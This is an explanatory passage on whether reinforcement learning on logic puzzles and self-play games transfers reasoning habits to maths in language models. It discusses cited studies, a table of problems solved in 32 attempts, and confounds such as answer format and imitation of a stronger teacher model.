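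Answer format is a confound in any such study, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) shows how to check for it. The paper sorts wrong answers on a maths test into faulty reasoning and correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning cut reasoning errors from 26.6% to around 20%, while format errors were only 1.8% before training. Training on ordinary chat raised the maths score from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on maths, which raised it to 79.8%. This could mean that the model gained a general ability, or equally that it already knew the maths and needed only some practice using it.

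Some researchers check whether a reasoning procedure appears in the model's written solutions. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model trained by playing games against itself worked case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. The similar rates for case-by-case work don't establish transfer, because people and models often split maths problems into cases anyway. To show transfer, researchers also need to know how often the model did this in maths before training.

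Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, with no maths in this stage, and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult competition problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, to see whether the model could now solve problems it couldn't before or had only become more consistent on ones it already could.

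| Stage | Problems solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After imitating worked puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| With an added reward for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is too large to be chance. But the individual steps of 6 or 7 points are each only about one standard error if the runs are treated as separate samples, so it is uncertain how much each stage contributed. After the model had imitated the puzzle solutions, the average number of checking steps in its maths solutions rose from 0.1 to 4.0. This is direct evidence, which the 2023 scores could not provide, that a habit learned on puzzles carried over to maths.

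This finding is still narrower than "puzzles teach general reasoning". The model kept all the maths it had learned earlier, and Maniparambil and colleagues describe the gain as better search and checking over existing knowledge. The puzzle solutions it imitated came from DeepSeek Reasoner, a much stronger model, so it may have learned that model's way of working rather than anything particular to puzzles. Training it to imitate the same teacher on an unrelated subject would help to separate these explanations. The counted steps also don't always rise with the score. During plain reinforcement learning, backtracking fell by 80% while the share of problems solved went up.
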